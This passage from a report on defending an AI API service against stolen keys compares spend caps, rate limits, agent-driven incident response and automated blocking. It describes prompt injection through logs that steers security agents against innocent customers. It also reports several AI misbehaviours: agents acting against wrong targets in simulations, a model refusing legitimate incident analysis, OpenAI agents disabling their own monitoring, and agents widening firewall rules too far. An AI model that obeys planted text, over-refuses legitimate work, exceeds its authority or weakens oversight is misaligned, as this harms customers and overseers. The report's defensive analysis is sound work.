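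Some providers also limit how quickly use can grow. Anthropic's ramp limit is the customer's highest recent use per minute plus a fixed step. OpenAI advises customers above one million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. A sudden surge in use from theft would hit such a limit, but so might a surge from the company's own customers all returning after an outage.

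The invented company could apply the same idea to each key. If the customer's recent peak is 15,000 tokens a minute and the step is also 15,000, the thief could use 30,000 tokens in the first minute, 45,000 in the second, and so on. Half an hour of theft would cost about $37 instead of $360. A customer whose use is growing would not need to ask for a higher limit.

A spending cap limits money over a longer period, usually a month. It may stop use or only send a warning:

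| Control | When spending reaches the limit | How use resumes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI spend alert | Sends a warning | Use never stops |
| OpenAI hard spend limit | Refuses requests | Next month, or after the customer raises or removes the limit |
| Anthropic monthly spend cap | Refuses requests | Next month, or after a move to a higher tier |
| Google Cloud spend cap | Refuses new requests but finishes those in progress | Next month, or after the customer lifts the cap |
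| AWS budget alert | Sends a warning | Use never stops |
| AWS budget action with a deny policy | Refuses model calls | After the policy is gone |

The same setting can also behave differently over time. In May 2024 the software developer Willison, in *OpenAI*, welcomed a new cap that would reject further requests once a project reached its monthly budget. *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, quotes a description of the budget as a soft threshold that let requests continue. According to *Spend limits*, OpenAI now offers both a soft threshold and a hard limit, and customers have to turn on the hard limit.

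Even hard caps take effect late. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* puts the delay for project caps at about ten minutes, and customers pay for what they use in that time. At the rate of the largest reported theft, ten minutes of use would cost about $20,800. In *~500$ in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, a user reports that spending reached €1,006.55 in May 2026 despite a limit of €600. A ten-minute delay would explain that overrun only if charges averaged about €41 a minute.

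AWS budgets are much slower, because AWS typically updates their data every 8 to 12 hours. AWS re:Post's *Governing Amazon Bedrock Costs* shows how a budget alert can start a function that denies a team access to models. With a 12-hour delay, the invented thief could spend $8,640 before the alert started the function. The article's example policy denies the team's cloud role access to every Bedrock foundation model. That works when each team has its own role, but at the invented company it would cut off every customer.

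Lifting a spend cap also has risks. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, service can take up to an hour to return to normal. The lifted cap won't trigger again that month unless the customer raises its amount, so a company that lifted it before revoking a stolen key would lose the cap's protection.

A monthly cap for the whole company is therefore a last resort. The company's normal model bill is $7,500 a day, or about $225,000 a month, so it might set the cap at $250,000. On the first day of the month, a thief spending $2,083 a minute could use it up in two hours, and all the company's customers would lose service until the next month unless someone raised the cap.

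A daily budget for each key, which the gateway tracks from token counts, is faster and affects only one customer. The average account spends $1.50 a day, and eight hours at the busiest account's rate cost $36. With a budget of $40, the gateway would stop the hypothetical thief in a little over three minutes, about half the time the fastest loop through the SIEM takes.

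## Letting a language model investigate and respond

A daily budget stops the thief's spending, but someone still has to find out how the thief got the key and what else they accessed. Security teams have begun to give some of this work to language models. A model can summarise an alert, propose a firewall rule or playbook step, or carry the step out. A bad summary misleads an analyst, and a bad proposal has no effect until someone accepts it, but a model with write access to the firewall can cut off customers before anyone notices.

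Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers published between January 2023 and March 2026. They conclude that researchers have built agents that can act, but have not yet bounded their authority or made their behaviour auditable. They also warn that an agent that changes access policies carries different risks from one that summarises alerts, so good results with summaries are weak evidence for giving a model more power. Chitraju and Pritom (2026), in *LLMs in DevSecOps*, found that only four of the 21 studies they mapped covered monitoring, and they list trustworthy automatic repair among the remaining gaps.

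### Summaries and reconstructions

Some teams already use models to write reports. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an interview study, quotes a practitioner who was testing model-written text for incident reports and doubted that customers would find it good enough. The practitioner's team later put it into production. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) cites a 2025 evaluation by Kramer and colleagues, in which models struggled to write incident summaries without structured reasoning and tools, and needed human help to write effective ones.

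Models are especially useful when there is too much for people to read. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the preliminary account in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), the responders used language-model agents to reconstruct more than 17,000 events. The safety filters of leading commercial models blocked the analysis, so they used GLM 5.2, which anyone can download and run. A log full of attack code can look like a request for help with an attack. The invented company should therefore test its chosen model on old incident logs in advance and keep a second model ready.

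### From alert to tool call

InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations* describes a system that does all three jobs for part of a telecom company's 5G network. CNCF's *Why cloud native belongs at the heart of agentic AI* (2026), by the same engineer, identifies the company as Orange.

A small statistical model first scores each event on 17 measurements, which takes microseconds, and only unusual events reach the language models. A triage agent classifies the event and looks up the affected equipment. One agent then drafts a detection rule while another proposes a way to contain the threat. The second agent can read network information at this stage but can't change anything. A reviewer agent must approve every new rule, containment step and firewall change.

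To check whether an action is safe, the reviewer sends a structured description of it to OPA rather than to a language model. OPA is a program that applies written policies and always returns the same decision for the same description. It can decide to execute the action, reject it or send it to an analyst with the agents' reasoning attached. Under the article's example policy, the system can contain a threat on its own only if the action could affect no more than 0.2% of customer traffic, the proposing agent's confidence is at least 90%, the action is reversible, and the equipment isn't on a list of sensitive items.

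At the invented company, 0.2% of traffic is about ten average accounts. Suspending one key would usually pass the 0.2% test, and denying the cloud role would fail it. The article's example code rejects any action that fails, but its text describes sending such actions to an analyst. Sending them to an analyst is better, because denying the cloud role is sometimes the right response to a stolen credential and a person should see the proposal.

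The policy also depends on the proposing agent's own estimates of its confidence and of the share of traffic at risk. A fixed rule can't correct a bad estimate. The invented company could at least calculate the share of traffic from the gateway's log.

InfoQ reports that the average times to detect and to respond each fell by about 40%. The operator compared the system with its previous one on the same classes of incident, using an internal benchmark and its incident records. The article gives no times in minutes and doesn't separate the effect of the language models from that of the new filter and policies. In June 2026 CNCF described the system as still in development, with a rollout under way, so the figures may not reflect routine use across the whole network. A 40% cut in the invented company's 30-minute wait for an analyst would save the company $144 on an unrestricted stolen key.

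The agents also wrote more than 80 detection rules. Human work on each new rule fell from about three hours to 15 minutes, saving about 220 hours over 80 rules. The engineer advises against this design for organisations that write few rules, which probably include the invented company. Writing useful policies took more work than the engineer expected, especially setting the limits on affected traffic. The engineer would now add a second reviewer to check whether each action had the intended effect.

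### Firewall rules written by a model

The security company CrowdSec uses language models to propose firewall rules. It tracks about 100 new software vulnerabilities a month and writes a rule for each. In its first attempts, it prompted a model for rules, but they were sometimes wrong, and a person then had to start again.

CrowdSec's newer tool connects a model to more than 20 helper programs through MCP. A user can point the model to a blog post about a vulnerability and ask for a rule. The model fetches a guide to the rule format, writes a rule and submits it to a syntax checker, trying again if the check fails. It then compares the rule with a list of common mistakes and tests it against a real exploit. In one example, the rule's syntax was correct but it missed the exploit, and the model discovered the mistake through the test.

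Testing a rule against the exploit gives much better evidence than a model's opinion of its own work, because the test shows whether the rule stops the exploit. The models were still confused by large amounts of data and failed at steps that seemed trivial, and prompt formatting affected the quality of their results. CrowdSec gives no error rate for the finished rules.

Each rule also needs a test for false positives, which can catch only the kinds of mistakes its examples cover. Suppose the invented company asks a model to stop a common jailbreak, and the model proposes blocking every request that contains the jailbreak's wording. The rule would pass a test on ordinary web traffic, but it would block the law firm's case file that quotes the jailbreak. The company would have to add documents like that to the test.

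The opposite mistake is to allow too much traffic. InfoQ describes agents that, when asked to fix a connection problem, keep widening a network rule until the problem disappears. Orange's system therefore has a separate check that rejects any rule allowing traffic from all sources, even if the reviewer has approved it.

### How agents performed in controlled tests

In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) used a simulator to test whether agents act only when they should. The simulated attacker sends a phishing email, uses stolen credentials, moves to other machines, reaches data and tries to steal it. The agent has 15 steps to read logs, emails and alerts, and it can isolate a machine, block a domain or reset a user's account. Four models each handled 40 incidents. The table converts the published percentages into counts.

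| Model | Incidents in which it acted | Of these, incidents with a wrong action | Actions taken after checking trusted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 (83%) | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 (72%) | 39% |
| Gemini 3 | 30 | 23 (77%) | 43% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 | 26 (70%) | 54% |

When the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they often acted against innocent targets as well. Barnes considers Sonnet 4.5 better calibrated than GPT-5.2 because it took a wrong action in only 45% of all incidents. Most of the difference between the two models comes from the 15 incidents in which Sonnet took no action. The scoring doesn't penalise an agent for leaving an attacker alone, so it may make caution look better than it is. The test didn't compare the models with human analysts, and much stronger models have appeared since it was run in January 2026.

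*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested investigation in more depth. The researchers attacked ten cloud machines over real network connections, then gave 23 models a copy of each disk along with the security product's alerts, which covered only 30–40% of the attacker's actions. The models wrote reports and a repair plan but didn't carry anything out, so the test didn't measure any harm the repairs might cause.

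The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 79.0% for finding the problems and 65.7% for planning the repairs. No model found and fixed everything on any machine. Most planning errors were omissions rather than harmful steps. A typical plan stopped the malicious program but didn't replace the leaked passwords. The equivalent at the invented company would be deactivating a stolen key but missing the second key the thief had created.

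Opus 4.7 also refused to work on one of the ten machines, and Wang and colleagues left that machine out of its average. During a real incident, a refusal is as bad as a score of zero. If the refusal were counted that way, Opus 4.7's scores would fall to 71.1% and 59.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have the best repair plans, at 61.2%.

### Hostile text in the logs

An agent that investigates attacks has to read text that attackers wrote. The sender of a request chooses its user-agent string and its prompt, and both can end up in a log. A model that reads the log may treat a sentence planted there as an instruction. Prompt injection usually requires the attacker to get hostile text into a document that the victim will open, but here the defender's systems collect the text and deliver it to the agent.

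An attacker might want the agent to treat the attack as harmless or to act against someone else. In the second case, the agent could use the invented company's own tools to take an innocent customer offline.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, found that planted text distorted the output of one small, older model in 26.6% of cases on average. The best of their simple defences reduced this to 11.8%. Summaries were the easiest output to distort, which makes summarising less safe than it seems, because an analyst who reads a reassuring summary may never open the log. Planted text can also influence what agents do. In Barnes's simulator, the most effective type influenced an action in 15–25% of incidents, depending on the model.

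*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes research in which misleading operational data led agents to compromise the systems they managed. Cleaning the data according to its expected structure blocked these attacks without hurting normal performance.

Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, used extra model calls to screen the main model's inputs and outputs. The input filter caught 94.5% of 200 hostile inputs, compared with 25% for the model alone, and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 ordinary log lines. But the median time per call rose from 0.3 to 14 seconds. An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5.5% chance of getting past the filter, 50 attempts would give a 94% chance of at least one success.

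The agent is safer if it sees only the text it needs. For a volume alert, ordinary code can supply the key's identifier and the number of requests and tokens, and an attacker can't hide instructions in any of these. If the content of the prompts matters, a separate model with no tools can read them and choose from a few fixed labels, such as "contract questions" or "repeated jailbreak attempts". The label may be wrong, but it can't carry instructions to the agent that acts. The key or address to restrict should also come from the gateway's record, so that planted text can't make the agent restrict a different customer.

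### A fixed checker in front of the tools

Even with these precautions, an agent will sometimes request the wrong action, so the next safeguard is a fixed program between the agent and its tools. In Koutidis and colleagues' design, the model can only choose from a short list of actions, such as blocking an address, stopping a process or disabling a user, and supply the target. Ordinary code then checks the target's format and builds the command.

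In a live test with 54 alerts, the model proposed 41 actions, and the system held them all for manual approval. In 36 cases the model correctly proposed blocking the attacker's address. In one case it chose the right action but took the target from the wrong field, an error the format check would have caught. In the other four, someone was misusing a valid account, and the model proposed blocking the address instead of disabling the account, so the attacker could have continued from another address. Koutidis and colleagues count these errors as contained because blocking an address is on the list of allowed actions. The list prevents the model from inventing actions, but not from choosing the wrong one, and the format check would not have stopped these proposals because the address was valid.

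*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) adds a checker that holds each tool request before it takes effect. The checker allows a repair only if a valid approval arrived within the last six recorded steps and the agent saved a checkpoint within the last three. Trusted code records the approval, so a model can't create one by claiming that somebody agreed. A second checker examines the destination and text of any report the agent sends out.

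Ferrando first tested the checkers without a model, on scripted sequences containing 34 tool requests, six of them unsafe. With both checkers on, the system blocked all six and allowed the other 28. With either checker alone, two unsafe requests got through. The test with a language model consisted of only four single runs, using a model with three billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. One run finished safely, and in each of the other three the checker blocked the intended request. These results show that the parts work together, but they don't measure how often a model would make unsafe requests or how well the checker would handle real incidents.

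Ferrando also proves that no unsafe action can take effect if every action passes through the checker, the checker handles actions one at a time and rejects every unsafe one, and a rejection or fault stops the action. An agent that also had its own cloud credential could bypass the checker, which would break the first condition. Rejecting every unsafe action is harder to guarantee, because someone first has to define "unsafe" correctly.

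An approval also has to specify its target. When Ferrando removed the incident labels from the checker's records in another scripted test, an approval for one incident let through a report about another. The same fault could let the invented company's agent use an approval for the thief's key to suspend a different customer.

The invented company could give its checker these rules:

| Request from the agent | What the checker requires |
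|---|---|
| Lower one key's limit | The key matches the alert, and the agent has made fewer than 20 such changes in the past hour |
| Suspend a key | A person approved suspending this key within the past ten minutes |
| Block an address | A person approved blocking this address, and it isn't on the allow list |
| Deny the cloud role | Always refuse and alert a person |
| Change logging, detection rules or the checker | Always refuse and alert a person |

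If planted text caused the agent to lower limits for innocent customers, the hourly cap would keep the harm to about $1,000 an hour, at $50 per customer. The last rule matters even without an attacker. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

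Fixed checks are also fast. In Ferrando's timing tests, a checker that answered immediately added about 0.3 milliseconds to a tool call.

### Speed against the cost of a confident error

In *Autonomous AI Defense*, Aubley (2026) argues that defenders should let AI detect and remove threats at machine speed. The speed and cost of the thefts described earlier support this argument. Such products are already on sale. *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (SecurityInfoWatch, 2026) describes one that contains high-confidence threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts without waiting for a person.

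That is a good case for automation, but a weaker one for giving a language model write access. A fixed playbook can lower a rate limit as soon as an alert arrives, whereas the model in Koutidis and colleagues' test took 19 to 58 seconds to propose an action. The model's advantage is in situations that no playbook covers, but those are also where its past record is the least informative guide to how it will perform.

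Vuksan (2026) disagrees in *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, arguing that fast verdicts need stronger evidence. Vuksan's example is the 3CX breach, in which attackers tampered with a business phone program. Vuksan recommends testing agents before letting them close alerts. Closing an alert doesn't change the firewall, but if the attack was real, the attacker remains inside and no analyst looks again.

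The harm an error does depends heavily on the action. In Barnes's simulator, the agents took 42 to 44 wrong actions for every 100 correct ones, so about 30% of their actions were wrong. Suppose the invented company's agent had the same error rate and acted on ten alerts a day, seven of them real. Suppose also that an analyst would otherwise have reached each alert after 30 minutes.

| Agent's action | Theft prevented | Harm to legitimate customers |
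|---|---|---|
| Lower the limit | $2,436 | $150 |
| Suspend the key | $2,520 | $6,000 |

An agent this unreliable would still be useful if it could only lower limits, but it would do more harm than good if it could suspend keys. At the highest reported rate of theft, $2,083 a minute, however, even suspending keys would save more than it cost.

For ordinary thefts, a playbook can lower the limit and the agent can then gather evidence for the person who decides whether to suspend the key. The agent could earn the authority to suspend keys itself by showing that it is right more than 99.4% of the time, the threshold the cost rule sets for suspension. About 500 correct proposals in a row would establish that with 95% confidence. At ten alerts a day this would take 50 days, and the count would have to start again whenever the company changed the model.

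## How automated blocking harms legitimate users

An agent that is right 99.4% of the time would still suspend an innocent customer about once in every 167 suspensions. Customers who share an address with strangers, or whose address an attacker can imitate, are much more likely than average to lose service mistakenly.

### Addresses that many people share

IPv4 has only about 4.3 billion addresses, and the registries that allocate them had run out of new ones by the early 2010s. Many internet providers therefore use carrier-grade network address translation (CGNAT), which replaces the addresses of many households or phones with one public address. Only that address is visible to websites, and the people who share it usually don't know that they do.

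Company proxies and virtual private networks (VPNs) also send many people's traffic through a few addresses, and cloud software can too. If ten of the invented company's customers use the same hosted automation tool, all their requests may come from that tool's addresses.

Suppose a firewall limits each IP address to 100 requests a minute, and 300 people behind one address each send a request every two minutes. Together they send 150 requests a minute, so the firewall refuses a third of them, although nobody is doing anything unusual. Cloudflare gives a smaller example, in which several people in one apartment building open the same site and the sudden run of requests looks like bot traffic.

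*One IP address, many users*, a 2025 study for Cloudflare by Giotsas and Fayed, measured how often this happens. Web requests have no label that identifies a shared address, so the researchers first collected examples. They used more than 9,000 measurement devices around the world to trace the path from each device to its own public address. If the path included an address from a range reserved for carriers' address-sharing equipment, the device was probably behind CGNAT. They also searched public records for address names containing words such as "cgnat", and collected VPN addresses from directories and by subscribing to VPN services.

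This gave them about 200,000 CGNAT addresses, 180,000 VPN and proxy addresses, and nearly 900,000 addresses with a single subscriber. They trained a classifier to tell the three groups apart, mainly by how varied their traffic was, since one machine scanning the internet can send as many requests as a thousand people, but its requests are much more alike. On blocks of addresses held out of training, the classifier was 98% accurate, measured against labels that were themselves partly inferred.

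The researchers then found that Cloudflare's customers rate-limited CGNAT addresses three times as often as other addresses, although bots sent a similar median share of the requests from each, at 4.8% for CGNAT addresses and 4.7% for the others. The mean share was lower for CGNAT addresses, at 7% compared with 13.1%. Giotsas and Fayed think the likely reason for the extra rate limiting is that many people share each CGNAT address. The bot figures come from Cloudflare's own classifier, but its errors would have to be very large to explain a threefold difference.

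The harm is greatest where addresses are scarce. North American and European organisations received the largest blocks of IPv4 addresses decades ago, and the study found the most users per address in much of Africa and South Asia. A limit of 100 requests a minute per address therefore leaves fewer requests for each user in those regions than in Canada. Researchers at the Multi-Service Networking Workshop (2025) argued that people who don't choose CGNAT "shouldn't be punished for it".

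The invented company can avoid most of this by acting on the key or the login session whenever a request has one. It then needs limits per address only for requests without a valid key. On its website, it can show a challenge before it blocks anyone. It could also raise an address's limit as more established accounts use it. New accounts shouldn't count, or an attacker could open 50 of them to raise the limit.

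### Blocks that an attacker provokes

An attacker can also use automated blocking to shut out someone else. When a request passes through a proxy, the next machine receives it from the proxy's address. The original address is passed on in a header, usually X-Forwarded-For, and each proxy adds the address from which it received the request. But the sender can put someone else's address in that header before the request reaches the first proxy.

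Suppose an attacker's address is 203.0.113.9 and a law firm's office uses 198.51.100.7. The attacker sends 400 invalid keys and writes the law firm's address in the header each time. The company's firewall adds the real address, so the gateway receives "198.51.100.7, 203.0.113.9". If the gateway's software treats the first entry as the sender, the law firm appears in the log to be testing stolen keys, and the playbook blocks its 200 lawyers but not the attacker.

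A more precise detector would not prevent this, because somebody really is testing keys. The cost rule must use the probability that the attacker is using this address, not just the probability that an attack is taking place.

The remedy is to trust only the header entries that the company's own machines wrote. The address to use is the last entry if one proxy sits in front of the gateway, and the second from the end if there are two. A simpler method is for the outermost proxy to delete any incoming copy of the header and write a new one. The gateway must also refuse connections that bypass the firewall, because anyone who connects directly can write the whole header. Forging the address of the connection itself is much harder, because replies would go to the machine at the forged address and the connection would never open.

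Attackers can also use account lockouts to block legitimate users. If a login page locks an account for half an hour after five wrong passwords, anyone who knows a customer's email address can keep that customer out with 240 requests a day. The company can instead slow down login attempts for each combination of account and IP address, and exempt devices that have logged in to the account before.

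A thief with a customer's key may want only to disrupt that customer. Suspending the stolen key is still right, but it causes that disruption. If each customer has two keys, the company can suspend the stolen one and the customer's software can switch to the other.

AI services give attackers an easier way to get a legitimate user blocked. An attacker could email the law firm a contract with a jailbreak hidden in the text. The firm's agent would submit the jailbreak in every call about that contract, and after 300 calls the firm would look like a persistent attacker. The application should count hostile text from documents separately from hostile text the user typed.

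Some partners need extra protection because blocking them affects every customer. For example, if an attacker caused the playbook to block the company's payment service, no customer could renew. An allow list helps, but it identifies the partner by address, which an attacker may be able to fake by changing a header. A certificate that the partner's software presents on each connection is better because an attacker can't forge it that way.

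### Blocks that miss

Many attackers change addresses faster than a playbook can block them. Suppose an attacker moves to a new address every five minutes, and the playbook takes six minutes at its fastest to block each one, so every block takes effect a minute after the attacker has left. In a day the playbook blocks 288 addresses without stopping the attacker. If 2% of those addresses also serve one legitimate account each, and each wrong block costs $50, the playbook does $288 of harm a day.

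The loop can also slow down unexpectedly. On 25 November 2026, Cloudflare warned customers in *Firewall Configuration Delay* (2026) that changes to their custom lists and user-agent blocking rules might take longer than usual to apply.

Internet providers also reassign addresses often, which is partly why Giotsas and Fayed analysed traffic in 24-hour periods. A week-long block on a home connection's address may therefore affect a different customer for most of that week.

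Rules that match a pattern of behaviour also go out of date. GitHub's *When protections outlive their purpose* describes how users of the code-hosting site complained on social media about "too many requests" errors during light browsing. Staff traced the errors to emergency rules from past attacks. The rules combined fingerprints of the sender's software with signs specific to GitHub. These patterns had once been closely associated with abuse, but later they also matched some ordinary logged-out visitors.

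GitHub had followed the advice to combine signals. Only 0.5–0.9% of the requests that matched the fingerprints also matched the second test, but the firewall blocked every one that did. It wrongly blocked three or four of every 100,000 requests. At the invented company's million requests a day, that would be 30 to 40 blocked requests, too few to notice on a chart of total traffic. But if they all came from one average customer's account, they could be a fifth of the 200 requests it sends that day.

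GitHub needed some effort to find the cause, because any of several layers could have blocked the request and each logged in a different format. The company now treats emergency rules as temporary unless someone documents a decision to keep them. Systems should also log which rule caused each block.

When an attacker keeps changing IP address, the playbook should look for something that stays the same, such as the API key, the payment method or the wording of the prompts. It can also count the requests each block stops. If most blocks stop none, the playbook should stop blocking new addresses and alert an analyst.

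### Faulty changes that reach every server

The mistakes described so far affect some customers, but a faulty change to a shared control can affect all of them, as happened twice at Cloudflare in late 2025. ThousandEyes, which monitors internet outages, lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the services affected by the first outage.

*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Cloudflare, 2025) traces the outage to the model that produces Cloudflare's bot scores. The model reads a file listing the traits it uses. Software rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to the whole network so that the model could keep up with new bots. The file normally listed about 60 traits, and the servers could accept at most 200.

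At 11:05, staff changed the permissions on a database. The query that built the file relied on the old permissions, so it began to return duplicate rows. These pushed the file over the limit, and the program that handled traffic crashed when it read the file. Customers' visitors started to see errors at 11:28.

Servers on Cloudflare's older software did not crash but gave every request a bot score of zero, the score of an obvious bot. Customers with rules to block bots therefore blocked large numbers of real people.

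The diagnosis took time because only part of the database had the new permissions, so the file that the software rebuilt every five minutes was sometimes good and sometimes bad, and the network kept recovering and failing. Staff suspected an attack, especially after Cloudflare's separately hosted status page went down by coincidence. They tried limiting accounts to relieve one degraded service. At 14:24 they stopped the automatic updates, and by 14:30 they had restored most traffic with an old copy of the file.

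The second outage came from an urgent attempt to protect customers from a serious flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites (Cloudflare, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025*). Cloudflare's staff were gradually raising the limit on how much of each request the firewall inspects, from 128 KB to 1 MB. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so they turned it off through a different system, which sends settings to every server within seconds.

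Turning the tool off exposed an error that had been in the older software for years. The code skipped the test rules as intended, then looked for their results and failed because there weren't any. Staff had followed the normal procedure for disabling a rule, but nobody had used it on this type of rule before. The failure affected customers who accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

| | 18 November | 5 December |
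|---|---|---|
| What people did first | Changed database permissions | Turned off a firewall testing tool |
| What software did | Built a faulty file and sent it to every server | Sent the new setting to every server |
| How it ended | People stopped the updates and restored an old file | People reversed the setting |
| Time until most traffic recovered | About three hours | 25 minutes |

Cloudflare's recovery plan, *Code Orange* (2025), puts the length of the first failure at about two hours and ten minutes, which is shorter than the times in the company's original report imply. It identifies the instant spread of changes as the main thing the two outages shared. Cloudflare already released new software in stages and reversed it automatically if errors rose, but it did not do the same for settings. By 2026, it had built a system that handles most internal changes in this way.

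The invented company has to weigh the safety of a gradual change against the delay. Suppose it tests each change to a shared firewall rule on a few servers for five minutes. If a thief is spending $12 a minute, the delay costs the company another $60. A five-minute outage for all 5,000 accounts would cost about $16,700, based on the earlier estimate of $20 per account for half an hour. The test is therefore worthwhile if it prevents such an outage more than once in about 280 changes. If the thief is spending $2,083 a minute, the delay costs about $10,400, and the test would have to prevent an outage in about 62% of changes. Suspending one key affects only one customer, so the company can do that immediately.

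Mistakes of this kind continued in 2026. On 22 January, an error in an automated routing policy caused Cloudflare to accidentally announce some internet routes from a router in Miami. In November, banks and the National Security Agency reportedly linked US outages to rushed repairs of flaws that AI had found (Stanciuc, 2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*). Neither case involved blocking a suspected attacker, but security teams work under the same time pressure when they change a firewall during an attack.

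### When the control itself fails

A control that stops working can fail open, letting requests through unchecked, or fail closed, refusing them. Cloudflare now tries a third option first, which it calls "fail stale", where a server that can't read a new file keeps using the last good one. If there isn't one, the server fails open or closed depending on whether reduced protection would be better than no service. For bot scores, Cloudflare chose to fail open.

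If the gateway loses contact with the database of keys and relies on a copy from ten minutes ago, a key that the company suspended five minutes ago works again. An old copy of the block list also still contains addresses whose blocks should have ended. The company should therefore set a maximum age for each copy.

Refusing everyone usually costs much more than missing one attack. If the token limiter fails for half an hour and the gateway refuses all requests, the company loses about $100,000. If the gateway lets them through, a thief using a stolen key costs the company $360. Refusing all requests would be cheaper only if about 280 or more thieves were active at once. But the calculation is different for a control that prevents a single harmful action.

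| Control that fails | What the company should do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bot score or prompt label | Let the request through | Most requests are harmless, and other checks still apply |
| Token limiter | Apply a fixed limit on each machine | Customers keep their service and theft stays limited |
| Key check | Use a recent copy, then refuse | Without it, anyone could use the service |
| Approval of an agent's payment | Refuse | One wrong payment is enough to do harm |

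Attackers can exploit a control that fails open. If very long prompts make a classifier time out, an attacker can add 50 pages of filler to a jailbreak to get it past the check. The company can refuse the requests that caused the failure, or send them to a slower classifier, and let the rest through.

A missing result also needs its own value. The old Cloudflare software turned "no score" into zero, and customers' rules treated zero as proof of a bot, so those customers failed closed without choosing to. Filters that read prompts can have the same problem. In October 2026, Cloudflare's *Issues with AI Security for Apps* (2026) reported intermittent failures in unsafe-topic detection. Customers who use the topic labels have to decide in advance how to handle a prompt that doesn't get one.

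### A cap on automated blocks

A cap on automated blocks limits how much damage a faulty rule can do before a person looks at it. Suppose the playbook normally blocks three addresses an hour. If the blocks are independent, it would exceed ten in an hour by chance about 0.03% of the time, or two or three hours a year. An eleventh block in an hour therefore suggests a large attack, a broken rule or an attacker who keeps changing address, all of which an analyst should investigate. The earlier playbook allows 50 active blocks, each lasting an hour, so a cap of ten new blocks an hour would give a much earlier warning.

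Suspensions need a cap even more. If a badly written rule suspended all 5,000 accounts after a product launch like the one described earlier, at a harm of $2,000 per account, the total would be $10 million. A cap of ten suspensions an hour would limit that to $20,000 in the first hour.

The cap on suspensions also delays the response to some real thefts. If someone steals 30 keys at once, the playbook suspends ten, and the other 20 cost the company $7,200 in the half hour before an analyst gets to them. The company can reduce this to $240 by letting the playbook lower the limits on the remaining keys after it has used up its suspensions. The cap on these reductions can be higher, perhaps 200 an hour, because each mistake costs only $50.

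If all actions share a single cap, an attacker could use it up by triggering ten worthless blocks and then start the real theft. Each type of action should have its own cap, and reaching it should page someone at once. The cap should also count the accounts affected, because one block on a shared address may cut off 30 customers.

Even a large provider's automated restrictions can affect too many accounts. On 19 May 2026, Google Cloud wrongly suspended the account of Railway, a company that hosts other companies' software (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026, *Incident Report*). Birchtree's *Google suspended Railway's account, taking down their entire platform for hours* quotes Railway as saying that an automated action had affected many Google Cloud accounts and that Google had not contacted individual customers first. A cap on how many accounts an automated action can affect might have stopped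 this one after the first few, but nobody outside Google can be sure without knowing why its software acted.

### Losing the service and getting it back

Railway's case also shows that the harm can last for hours after a block is lifted. According to webhosting.today (2026), Railway identified the suspension at 22:19 and filed an emergency ticket three minutes later. Google restored access at 22:29, but Railway then had to bring back its storage, network and databases in stages so that the returning traffic wouldn't overload them. It declared the incident over at 07:58, about nine and a half hours after Google lifted the suspension.

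InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) reports that Railway has 3 million users. Some of them had software running on other providers' machines, which kept working until Railway's stored network routes expired and then went offline too. Railway's engineers accepted responsibility for a design in which one provider's action could do so much damage.

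People who use an AI model in their daily work can depend on it just as much. In April 2026, Anthropic's automated safeguards mistakenly suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, and employees lost access to important workflows and data (OECD, *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations*, 2026). In the notice, which NDTV quotes, Anthropic attributed the suspension to a high volume of signals of policy violations and said its team had reviewed them. If so, the reviewers mistakenly approved suspending the whole company.

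The notice did not explain what Belo had done wrong and offered a web form for appeals. Molina, Belo's chief technology officer, complained publicly. Anthropic later restored access, and Molina called the suspension an apparent false positive. Tom's Hardware reports that many other users claimed to have been filling in the same form for months without success. On Google's forum, in *Antigravity / Gemini Code Assist Disabled (403 ToS Violation)*, a user who had first appealed in early March 2026 was still locked out of Google's AI coding tools on 20 April. These reports come from the users themselves, some of whom may have broken the rules, but a six-week wait still harms those who did not.

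Anthropic (2025) reports that in the first half of 2025 it banned 690,000 accounts, received 35,000 appeals and reversed about 1,000 bans. In the second half it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. About 3% of appeals succeeded in each period, though some appeals may have been against earlier bans.

The low rate doesn't prove that the bans were accurate. Many of the accounts were probably disposable, with owners who had no reason to appeal, but some legitimate users also give up or never find the appeal form. If the 655,000 accounts without an appeal in the first half of 2025 included wrong bans at only a tenth of the rate found among appeals, that would add about 1,900 wrong bans to the 1,000 that Anthropic reversed.

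Reading appeals is cheap compared with leaving a wrong suspension in place. If an analyst costs the invented company $60 an hour and spends 15 minutes on each appeal, and 3% of appeals succeed, the company spends $500 for each customer it restores. A wrong suspension costs $2,000 in its first half hour. The company should therefore have a person read every appeal quickly, and offer a phone number for customers such as hospitals.

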